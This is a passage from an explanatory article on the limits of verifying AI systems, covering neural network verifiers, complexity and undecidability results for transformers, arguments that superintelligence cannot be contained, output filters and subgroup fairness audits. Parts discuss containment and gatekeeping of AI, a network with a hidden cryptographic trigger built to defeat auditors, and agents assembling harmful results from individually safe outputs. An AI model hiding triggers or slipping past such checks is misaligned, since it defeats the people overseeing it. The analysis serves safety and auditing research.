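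A proof with a wide margin is less vulnerable to rounding errors. If the bound on an interest rate is 9% and the legal maximum is 10%, tiny errors won't matter, but they might if the bound is 9.9999999%. The verifier's own arithmetic can also introduce rounding errors, since α,β-CROWN calculates its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to allow for these errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

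Rounding also caused trouble for the competition's scoring. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the allowed range, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that result to penalise a program that reported a proof.

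The programs that can handle millions of parameters mostly verify an idealised network. Another approach is to verify the code that actually runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier answered correctly for 11% of the pieces and wrongly for 3%. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so this approach does not yet work even for modest networks.

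### How far this is from a language model

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but some other developers do. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16.

Memory would be an obstacle even before running time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network whose one hidden layer had 262,144 units and about 4 gigabytes of weights. Calculating CROWN bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took almost 27 gigabytes, more than was available on the graphics processor that most competition entrants used. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed. During branch and bound, however, the slopes stored for each unit take up more memory than the weights, so dividing only the weights does not remove the bottleneck.

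Language models also use transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they include more complicated operations. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and use a simplified version of one standard component. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not solve more than a third of the instances.

The kind of property to be verified in a language model is a harder obstacle to overcome than the model's size. For an image classifier, small changes to an image and a switch to another label are both easy to write as inequalities. Nobody has a comparable formula for "gives dangerous advice", and a claim about every prompt covers far more inputs than a claim about small changes to one example. A language model also runs once for each token it produces and reads its own earlier output each time, so a claim about a 500-token answer covers 500 successive runs.

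The competition comes closest to verifying a chatbot with its two text classifiers. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the proposers reduced to 30. They generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

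The answer was yes for 418 boxes and no for 662. The verified network has a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the proofs do not cover the language model that supplies its input. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any actual sentence. A proof covers a new rewording only if the language model places it inside the box.

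## Do the hardness results show that AI systems cannot be verified?

Most of these theorems are sound, but they show only that no single checker can always give the right answer, within a reasonable time, about every system in some very broad class. Several writers have gone further and argued from such theorems that nobody will ever be able to verify an advanced AI system. But a developer usually needs an answer about one system, and can often choose how to build it.

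The theorems also differ in whether they limit the number of times a system runs and the length of its input. Verifying a ReLU network that runs once is NP-complete. Robot controllers and language models run repeatedly on the results of their earlier runs, and a language model can read texts of very different lengths. Without a limit on runs or text length, verification becomes much harder, and sometimes undecidable.

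### Counting steps in strokes or in digits

A neural network can take four numbers between 0 and 1 and return four new ones, which become its next input. A network that steers a vehicle works in a similar loop, because each command changes the situation it reads next. In the November preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied how hard it is to tell whether a four-number network with at most four units in each layer can reach a forbidden region within T passes from somewhere in an allowed region. They report that the difficulty depends on how T is written.

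The limit T is part of the instance's description, so the notation used for T changes the size of the instance. In unary notation, a number is a row of strokes, so a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. In binary, the same limit takes ten digits, and a limit of 2^100, about 10^30, takes 101.

- With T in unary, the problem is NP-complete. A starting point that leads to the forbidden region serves as a certificate. A checker can run all T passes in polynomial time because the description already contains T strokes.
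- With T in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Like chess on an n × n board, this problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.
- With no limit on the number of passes, the problem is undecidable.

Writing the step limit in unary or binary does not change how long the network runs. The unary result applies to limits small enough for a checker to step through, such as 1,000 control steps for a landing. The binary result also covers limits far too large to step through.

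In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's head, and another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape. The code uses the same base-4 digits as the earlier proof about width-4 networks, with 1 for a "0" and 3 for a "1". Leaving the state aside, a tape that continues with "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To move past the first symbol, the network calculates 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, the code for the remaining "0", and puts the digit 3 at the front of the left-hand number. The network carries out each step of the machine in a fixed number of passes, and it reaches the forbidden region exactly when the machine halts. The third number is scratch space, and the fourth permanently records whether the network has read an invalid digit.

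Bournez and colleagues show that one fixed network can simulate every Turing machine in this way, since the starting point can encode the machine's program as well as its input. Undecidability can therefore arise even in a small, fully known network, but only if its numbers are exact and can have unlimited digits. A standard 64-bit number holds only about 26 base-4 digits, so on ordinary hardware the simulation fails once the tape is longer than that. Four 64-bit numbers have at most 2^256 combinations of values, so the network must begin to repeat within about 10^77 passes. This makes verification computable, although trying every case remains infeasible.

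### Transformers and texts of unlimited length

Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws information from other positions according to scores the network calculates, a process called attention. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. Suppose a company wants to prove that its filter rejects every message with certain warning signs. The claim is false if the filter accepts even one such message, so the underlying question is whether a given transformer accepts any text at all.

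Sälzer and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable for an idealised class of transformers that can read texts of any length. A transformer passes a text through a fixed number of layers, so it has no loop that could run forever. But the text can contain the complete record of a computation, however long, and a transformer can be built to accept a text only if the whole record is correct. Their proof writes the record as a tiling puzzle, in which neighbouring tiles must match and each row is longer than the last. To compare a tile with its neighbour in another row, the transformer needs exact position numbers, which grow with the length of the text. The question stays undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to write down a position.

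The question is decidable for real models because they store each value in a fixed number of bits. If the model's position codes also repeat after some distance, as they often do in practice, the question is in NEXP (called NEXPTIME by Sälzer and colleagues). With arbitrary position codes, it is NEXP-hard.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows that another kind of transformer is hard to verify even with a fixed number of bits. In a unique-hard-attention transformer, each position takes information only from the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule picks the first or the last if several tie. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with exponential memory, and EXPSPACE contains NEXP.

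A transformer can check counting written out in its input even when its own arithmetic can't do that counting. Bergsträßer and colleagues give an example in which the transformer accepts only texts of the form 0000a#0001b#0010c#…, where a four-digit counter runs from 0000 to 1111 and certain letters may not follow one another. To verify the count, the transformer only has to check that each number is one higher than the last. They use counters like this to record computations on a tape of exponential length. The length of the shortest text that a transformer accepts can then be doubly exponential in N, a measure of the transformer's size, growing roughly like 2^(2^N). For N = 10, this is already about 10^308.

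| System | Limit | Complexity of deciding whether a bad input exists |
|---|---|---|
| Width-4 ReLU network, run repeatedly | T passes, T in unary | NP-complete |
| Width-4 ReLU network, run repeatedly | T passes, T in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Width-4 ReLU network, run repeatedly | None | Undecidable |
| Idealised transformer | n tokens, n in unary | NP-complete |
| Idealised transformer | n tokens, n in binary | NEXP-complete |
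| Idealised transformer | None | Undecidable |
| Transformer with fixed-width arithmetic and repeating position codes | None | In NEXP |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | None | EXPSPACE-complete |

A deployed language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, which is around a million in many current models. The rows with a limit of n tokens are therefore the closest match. The row with n written in unary fits better, because a million strokes are few compared with the billions of parameters in the model's description. A prompt that triggers a forbidden output is then a certificate that anyone can check by running the model. The hard part is finding such a prompt or showing that none exists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 prompts of a million tokens.

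The transformers in these papers still don't match deployed systems exactly. The NP-hardness proof assumes that the class includes the idealised transformers, with their exact position numbers. In a deployed model, each position usually takes a weighted average over many others, while in the unique-hard-attention model it uses just one. Chatbots also write text, while both papers study transformers that only accept or reject it. A chatbot that stops after a fixed number of tokens and has no memory outside its window is still a finite system. An agent that can save files and run other programs has much more memory, and if nothing stops its loop, it is closer to the systems with no limit.

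### A program that halts and then does harm

The best-known argument that nobody can control a superintelligence starts from the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, published it in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They define a superintelligent machine as a program R that reads an input D, the state of the world, and then acts on the world. In their 2016 preprint, the argument runs as follows:

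1. R and D can be arbitrarily complex, so R must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input.
2. R's programming language includes at least one operation that harms people and finishes in finite time.
3. To contain such machines, a checker must predict for every program and input whether the run will harm people. It blocks the run if so and allows it otherwise.
4. Consider a program that first runs a Turing machine T on an input I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out the harmful operation. It does harm exactly when T halts on I.
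5. A checker that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

The logic is correct, but the standard in step 3 is stricter than safety requires. A cautious checker that blocks every program it can't clear would never let a harmful one through. The theorem shows only that such a checker must also block some harmless programs. The checker's value depends on how many useful programs it can clear.

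The program in step 4 is fixed and only its input varies, so even one known design can be impossible to check on all its inputs. A common reply, which appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. This is true of the theorem, but the program in step 4 is not arbitrary. It cannot be checked on all its inputs because it runs whatever it receives for as long as that takes and acts on the outcome. If its developer limits the simulation to a million steps, predicting harm on any given input becomes computable, as does the halting problem under the same limit.

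Writing a program in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) doesn't always make it hard to check. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, wrote it in the Turing-complete language C and proved in 2009 that the code meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues nevertheless rejected the idea of restricting the programs. They argue that formal verification works for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change would need such a language, along with powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

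Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with a puzzle about Turing machines. The puzzle is to find the most symbols a machine with a given number of states can write before it halts, and no algorithm solves it for every number of states. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

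Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future AI systems.

### What a gatekeeper can still do

Most of the later impossibility arguments are preprints. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives one of the more careful ones. In its scenario, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never open a safe.

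Suppose a program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so no gatekeeper can certify this program today. A test run would settle the question only if it reached a counterexample.

Pérez-Acle proves that watching a program for long enough will expose any violation of this rule, but that no sound system of checkable certificates covers every safe program. A second rule is that a program's published report must not depend on a secret. Even some violations of the second rule are impossible to confirm, because a program that has published less with one secret than with another may have stopped or may just be slow.

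A time limit makes every such rule decidable, but a checker that is always right must run for almost the whole time limit on some programs. The proof applies the time-limited version of the halting argument to the checker.

In practice, a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. If the only programs it must admit are those that don't contain the command for opening the safe, and programs can't create new commands as they run, it can search the code for that command. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs that refer to themselves, and concluded that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

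### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the problem lies in generality itself. The paper assumes that a truly general AI can carry out any computation and rewrite its own program, and that its safety depends on how it behaves. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is safe. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to the rewriting process and proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

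Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be verified in principle. But a system that rewrites itself may become a different finite system, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures.

But a developer doesn't need a method that works for all finite structures or all possible changes. The system could install a new version only when it comes with a proof that the version is safe and will apply the same rule to later changes. It would miss some improvements for which nobody finds a proof, but every version it installed would be safe in the specified sense. Gumbau Mezquita regards such schemes as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. The disagreement is then largely about whether a system with this restriction still counts as general.

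The preprint also argues that a second AI can't supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. But a program that checks proofs can be much simpler than a system that finds them.

Gumbau Mezquita describes the limits as a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every system. The neural network verifiers already lack one of these properties each: CROWN is not complete, branch and bound is not fast, and SobolBox is not sound.

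*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) draws a conclusion that does not follow from its theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, a formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "this record of an AI decision complies with the policy, and its complexity is above n". The claim about complexity is enough to make these statements unprovable, because Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit.

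Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant decision above a given complexity, but this is false for some compliance rules. Suppose a record complies if its last bit is 0. Half of all records comply, many of them extremely complex, and anyone can certify each one by looking at its last bit.

### A tolerance too small to allow an error

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), another preprint, relies on complexity instead of undecidability. Yao assumes that capable systems can produce any pattern of safe and unsafe behaviour on a large set of inputs, and that a guarantee must cover the worst input. Yao also assumes that society tolerates fewer errors as systems become more powerful, so the permitted error rate approaches zero. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one catastrophic error per billion decisions, would fail about every 11.6 days.

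Yao then proves that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete, using a reduction from logical formulas much like the one for ReLU networks. Yao also claims that the problem remains coNP-complete when a small error rate is allowed, but the theorem requires that rate to be below the smallest possible non-zero error rate.

For the loan form with n yes-or-no fields, let the error rate be the share of the 2^n possible forms that get an illegal interest rate. One bad form gives an error rate of 1/2^n, so any tolerance below that allows no errors. With ten fields, 1/2^n is about one in a thousand, so a tolerance of one in a billion allows no bad forms. With 30 fields, the same tolerance allows one bad form, and the theorem no longer applies. With 100 fields, that tolerance allows about 10^21 bad forms.

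Yao nevertheless states that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because the threshold in the paper shrinks exponentially as systems become more complex. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the tolerances a regulator might set for a large model. It can still be hard to decide exactly whether an error rate exceeds the tolerance, but random tests can distinguish a rate well above it from one well below it.

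Yao also defends the focus on the worst case, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for loopholes and so make every deployment a worst case. But a safety claim about one system must cover the worst input to that system, whereas a hardness result is about the worst systems, such as networks that encode difficult logical formulas. An attacker can choose what to enter on the bank's form, but not which model the bank uses. If that model is the simple scorecard, the auditor can still find the worst input quickly.

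Großmann's position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026, preprint) brings together many of these results. Großmann acknowledges that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for general guarantees because rare failures add up when a system runs millions of times. That is a good reason to cover rare inputs, but not to require one method that works for every system.

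Both meanings apply when someone builds a network to defeat the verifier. Yao describes a system whose hidden trigger depends on a secret cryptographic key, so finding the trigger would require breaking the cryptography. An auditor who receives a network from an untrusted developer can't assume that it is one of the easy cases.

### Building a system that is easy to check

A developer can also avoid the hard cases by building a system from parts with proven properties. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* after a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether all its outputs are acceptable.

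An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks. Suppose a judge program can label each output acceptable or unacceptable. If the input has L bits, an auditor could in principle run the network and the judge on all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues concede that whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable but intractable.

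Knowing that a program halts on every input is not enough to make its safety decidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run a particular Turing machine for n steps, and print "unsafe" if the machine has halted by then and "safe" otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever prints "unsafe" means solving the halting problem for that Turing machine. The argument by Melo and colleagues works only because they also limit the length of the input.

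They suggest 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000 as an example of a tractable limit. At a billion checks a second, 2^80 checks would take about 38 million years.

Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output as the system produces it, and to replace any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The system can then never release an unacceptable output, whatever the network computes. If the legal maximum for the bank's interest rate is 10%, a single extra ReLU unit can do this:

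final rate = 10 − max(0, 10 − proposed rate)

A proposed rate of 9% stays at 9%, and a proposed rate of 14% becomes 10%. The final rate is 10% minus the output of a ReLU unit, which is never negative, so the rate can never exceed 10%. Interval bound propagation proves this at once, even if the rest of the network has billions of parameters. Verifying ReLU networks is still NP-hard in general, but the bank designed its network so that this limit is easy to verify.

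The guarantee covers only the legal maximum. If the network malfunctions and proposes 14% for someone who should pay 4%, that person still pays 10%. A filter also needs a default that is safe in every situation, which an aircraft in flight may not have.

Agents pose a further problem for filters, because the judge examines one output at a time and a series of acceptable outputs can have an unacceptable result. Großmann cites research in which people obtained harmful information by combining individually safe answers. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that putting a model in a loop can break their guarantee, and they propose a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They stress that the counter makes alignment decidable but does not make the agent aligned.

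### A proof about a model of the world

A guarantee about what happens outside the computer also needs a description of the outside world. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. According to Großmann, it aims to give quantitative guarantees by combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier.

Suppose a delivery van must always be able to stop within the 20 metres that its sensors can see. The world model includes the rule that a van travelling at v m/s and decelerating at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If the brakes achieve a = 5 and respond instantly, the van can travel at up to about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The verifier only has to check that a speed limiter enforces this limit. The neural network that chooses the route can have any complexity, because the proof doesn't depend on it.

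On ice, a might be 1, and the same van would need 100 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid for the model, but it wouldn't protect anyone standing 30 metres ahead. Adding ice to the model would lower the safe speed to about 23 km/h, but the model would still leave out other dangers, such as a child running out from between parked cars. Großmann objects that an accurate world model is already a strong assumption, especially in an open and changing environment.

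Großmann also objects that people can't fully specify harm in advance. Suppose an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. The same work could become dangerous if a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a similar binding process. Whether the system should have helped depends on facts that nobody knew when the specification was written.

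Harm can also come from a cycle in which every step follows the rules. Großmann describes research on software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the software sends even more police. This can happen even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. A verifier could prove that each day's patrol plan follows correctly from the data and still miss the cycle.

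The impossibility theorems also assume a definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues represent harm as a single operation in a programming language, and Pérez-Acle represents it as opening a safe. If nobody can define harm precisely, even a perfect verifier would have nothing definite to check.

Großmann accepts that systems can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. For example, a computer can check each connection against the rule "The agent never contacts an address outside this list". There is no such test for the claim that the system never harms a customer. A company can replace that claim with narrower rules and prove that the system follows each one, but no verifier can determine whether the rules cover every kind of harm.

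## Can an auditor check that a system is fair to every group?

To show that its lending model treats people equally, a bank might compare approval rates for men and women, and then for black and white applicants. A model can pass both comparisons and still treat combinations of race and gender unequally. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that approves every black man and every white woman, and no one else. The table shows how many people this model approves if 100 of each combination apply.

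| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A model can have a 50% approval rate for men, for women, for black applicants and for white applicants, yet approve every black man and no black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

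Checking every pair of attributes can also miss unfair treatment. Suppose the model approves an applicant when an even number of these statements are true: the applicant is black, is a woman, is over 40. If the three attributes are independent and evenly split, every group defined by one or two of them has a 50% approval rate, but the model rejects all black women over 40 because all three statements are true of them.

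Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, recall *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, a court case about the combination of race and sex. Five black women sued the company, and the evidence showed that its seniority system discriminated against black women hired after 1970 but did not show sex discrimination. The court did not let them sue specifically on behalf of black women. The judge was concerned that protected classes would proliferate.

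The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias but does not specify how to measure it. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations of attributes.

### Measuring the gap for one group

Statistical parity means that every group has the same approval rate. Kearns and colleagues extend it to combinations by giving each group a score:

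weighted gap = (group's share of all applicants) × (difference between the group's approval rate and the overall rate)

The difference counts as positive whether a group's approval rate is above or below the overall rate. A model is fair to a given tolerance if no group's weighted gap exceeds that tolerance. In the table, black women are a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

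The gap is weighted by group size because nobody can reliably estimate the approval rate of a tiny group. The weighting also allows a model to pass while treating a small group very badly. If the bank approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the weighted gap is only 0.005.

The auditor also has to decide which sets of people count as groups. Not every set can count, because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it wrongly rejected. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups with a simple description in terms of protected attributes, such as race, gender and age. These could be combinations such as "black, female and not over 40", or linear-threshold groups, which consist of everyone whose weighted sum of protected attributes passes a cut-off. Linear-threshold groups include all combinations of yes-or-no attributes and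 many groups that are harder to describe in words.

### Many more groups, slightly more data

An auditor can define a group by requiring, excluding or ignoring each yes-or-no attribute. So d attributes give 3^d groups, including the group of all applicants. The nine cells in the table above are the 3^2 groups for race and gender.

More groups also mean more chances for a misleading result, so the auditor needs more data, but not many times more. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit bound for a closely related measure, which compares each group's share of the approved applicants with its share of the rejected ones. Black women make up none of the approved applicants in the table and half of the rejected ones, a discrepancy of 0.5. Dividing the weighted gap by the approval rate times the rejection rate gives the same number,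 0.125/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Since the divisor is the same for every group, the same group is always worst on both measures, as Němeček and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper.

The last column below uses their bound to calculate how many records are enough. With that many records of approved applicants and the same number of records of rejected applicants, there is a 99% chance that the true largest discrepancy is at most 0.05 above the largest one in the data.

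| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | Time to list them at a billion a second | Records of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 387 million | 0.4 seconds | 134,000 |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 385 years | 275,000 |
| 100 | 5.2 × 10^47 | 1.6 × 10^31 years | 659,000 |

Going from 18 attributes to 40 multiplies the number of groups by about 31 billion but only roughly doubles the data needed. Each new attribute triples the number of estimates that could go wrong, but a fixed number of extra records offsets this by making a large error in any one estimate a third as likely. (*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies whether an auditor who can choose which cases to test needs fewer.) The statistical problem is therefore manageable, but an auditor with enough data still faces the computational problem of finding the group treated most unfairly.

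The weighting sometimes makes the search much shorter. A group's weighted gap can't be larger than its share of the applicants, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the auditor can skip every group smaller than 1%, along with all its subgroups. If 40 attributes are independent and evenly split, each additional requirement halves the group, so only groups defined by six or fewer attributes reach 1%. The auditor then has to check about 268 million groups instead of 10^19.

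This shortcut fails when attributes are rare. Suppose each of 100 attributes, such as particular disabilities or minority religions, applies independently to one applicant in a hundred. For any selection of these attributes, the group of applicants who have none of them includes at least 36% of all applicants. There are 2^100 possible selections, so at least 2^100 groups are too large to skip.

### An unfair group is a prediction rule

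Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to a machine learning problem called agnostic learning. A learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, choosing from a fixed class of simple rules. "Agnostic" means the learner doesn't assume that any rule in the class fits perfectly. In the weak version, the learner only has to do somewhat better than chance whenever some rule in the class does clearly better than chance.

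In an audit, the examples are the applicants and the labels are the model's decisions. The auditor sees only the applicants' protected attributes and doesn't need to know what other information the model uses. Suppose the model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, but only 60 of the 200 people in one group. The group's approval rate is 30%, which is 20 percentage points below the overall rate, and the group makes up 20% of applicants, so its weighted gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

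1. Turn the group into a rule: predict "rejected" for its members and "approved" for everyone else.
2. The rule is right about the 140 members whom the model rejected. It is also right about the 440 people outside the group whom the model approved.
3. That makes 580 correct predictions out of 1,000, compared with about 500 from guessing. The rule's advantage over chance, 8 percentage points, is twice the weighted gap.

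The calculation also works in reverse. When the overall approval rate is 50%, any rule that predicts the decisions with 58% accuracy picks out a group with a weighted gap of 0.04. A program that finds accurate rules can therefore find unfair groups, and vice versa.

With other approval rates, accuracy alone can be misleading. If the bank approves 90% of applicants, the rule "everyone is approved" is 90% accurate but does not single out a group that is treated unfairly. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only groups of the same size. Among these groups, the gap changes linearly with the rule's accuracy, so the auditor can look for the most and least accurate rules at each of a series of sizes.

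Learning theorists had already shown that, under standard assumptions, agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for combinations of yes-or-no attributes and for linear thresholds. Kearns and colleagues concluded that auditing for these groups is also intractable in the worst case, because the two problems are equivalent. But ordinary learning programs often find good rules in real data despite such results, and they also concluded that a program that does so on the bank's data can audit the bank's model.

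### Exact searches on census data

An auditor can also use a general solver for the search. In their 2025 paper, Němeček and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and others may take fractional values. One set of variables records which attribute values define the group, and another records which people belong to it. Linear constraints keep the two sets consistent, and the solver maximises the discrepancy. The search excludes groups with fewer than ten people in the data.

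They tested the method on US census data from 2018, with up to 380,000 records and 14 protected attributes. Some attributes have many possible values, so the largest case had more than five billion groups. The tests compared populations, such as Californians earning above and below $50,000, rather than the decisions of an AI system. In all but 13 of some 250 runs, the solver found the worst group and proved that no other was worse within ten minutes. The exceptions involved both many attributes and many records.

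The 2026 paper uses the same kind of search to train fair models. Each time the solver proposes a model, a second search finds the group that the model treats most unfairly. If the gap is too large, the solver adds a constraint for that group and continues. Often fewer than ten such constraints were enough, whereas requiring fairness for every group from the start would take an exponential number.

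An open-source toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), offers the exact search alongside a test of whether one named group stays within a tolerance.

### The Communities and Crime experiment

Kearns and colleagues used the Communities and Crime dataset to test a faster method that has no guarantee. Each of the dataset's 1,994 records describes a US community, and the task is to predict whether the community's violent crime rate is in the top 30%. They treated 18 of the 122 features as protected. Most of these concern race, such as the percentage of residents or police officers in each racial group.

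These features are numbers rather than yes-or-no attributes, and the groups were linear-threshold groups. Such thresholds can divide 1,994 communities in up to about 7 × 10^43 ways, far too many to list. The measure was the false positive rate, the share of lower-crime communities that the model wrongly labels high-crime. As before, the weighted gap is a difference in rates multiplied by a share, here the share of all communities that are both in the group and lower-crime.

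The experiment worked as a game between two programs, an auditor and a learner. In each round, the auditor used linear regression to look for a group whose false positive rate differed from the overall rate. If the gap exceeded the tolerance, the learner adjusted its model to reduce it. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

The resulting models balanced accuracy and fairness differently. At one end, a model misclassified about 12% of communities, and the worst group the auditor found had a weighted gap of 0.025. That would correspond to a 10-point difference in false positive rates if the group's lower-crime communities made up a quarter of the total. At the other end, the error rate was about 21% and the auditor found no gap. Labelling every community as lower-crime would give an error rate of 30%.

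This shows that a regression program can find unfair groups in real data and that a learner can use them to improve a model. Without an exact search to compare it with, we can't tell whether the auditor found the worst group each time. Kearns and colleagues also measured everything on the training data, so we don't know how fair the models would be to other communities.

### When the data follow a bell curve

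The worst-case results allow any pattern of applicants, so theorists have asked whether auditing becomes easier when the data follow a simple pattern. The usual test case is Gaussian data, in which the attributes are independent and each follows a bell curve.

Fast learning methods exist for data that follow a bell curve (Gaussian data), but they don't immediately give useful audits. A typical method guarantees only that its rule makes at most some constant multiple of the best rule's errors. If the best rule is wrong 45% of the time and the multiple is two, the method's rule could be wrong 90% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The standard way to strengthen a weak learner is to give some examples more weight than others, but the reweighted data may no longer be Gaussian. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025) concludes that the link between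 auditing and learning doesn't carry over to Gaussian data.

Hsu and colleagues found a way around this for linear-threshold groups that contain exactly half the population. For any fixed margin of error, their algorithm finds a group whose gap is within that margin of the largest gap, and it runs in time polynomial in the number of attributes. As the margin shrinks, the exponent and the amount of data required both grow. If the exponent were one divided by the margin, a margin of 0.1 with 18 attributes would require about 18^10 records, hundreds of times the number of people on Earth.

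They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a useful general guarantee for linear-threshold groups of other sizes, even if it only has to determine whether an unfair group exists. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors is hard. Several modern encryption methods rely on the difficulty of this problem, which is to detect a secret list of numbers behind a set of noisy equations. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extended the result to groups of exactly half the population.

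The construction hides the unfairly treated group behind a pattern of stripes. A secret formula gives each applicant a score, which is a weighted sum of their protected attributes. The scores follow a bell curve around zero. The model approves scores from 0 to 0.1, rejects those from 0.1 to 0.2, approves those from 0.2 to 0.3, and so on in both directions, with a little noise. Overall, it approves half of the applicants. But on the positive side, each approved stripe is slightly closer to the middle of the bell curve than the rejected stripe after it, so it contains slightly more people. Without the noise, the model approves about 52% of applicants with positive scores and 48% of the rest.

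An auditor who doesn't know the formula sees decisions that look like coin tosses. A fast algorithm that could reliably tell these decisions from real coin tosses would also solve Learning With Errors.

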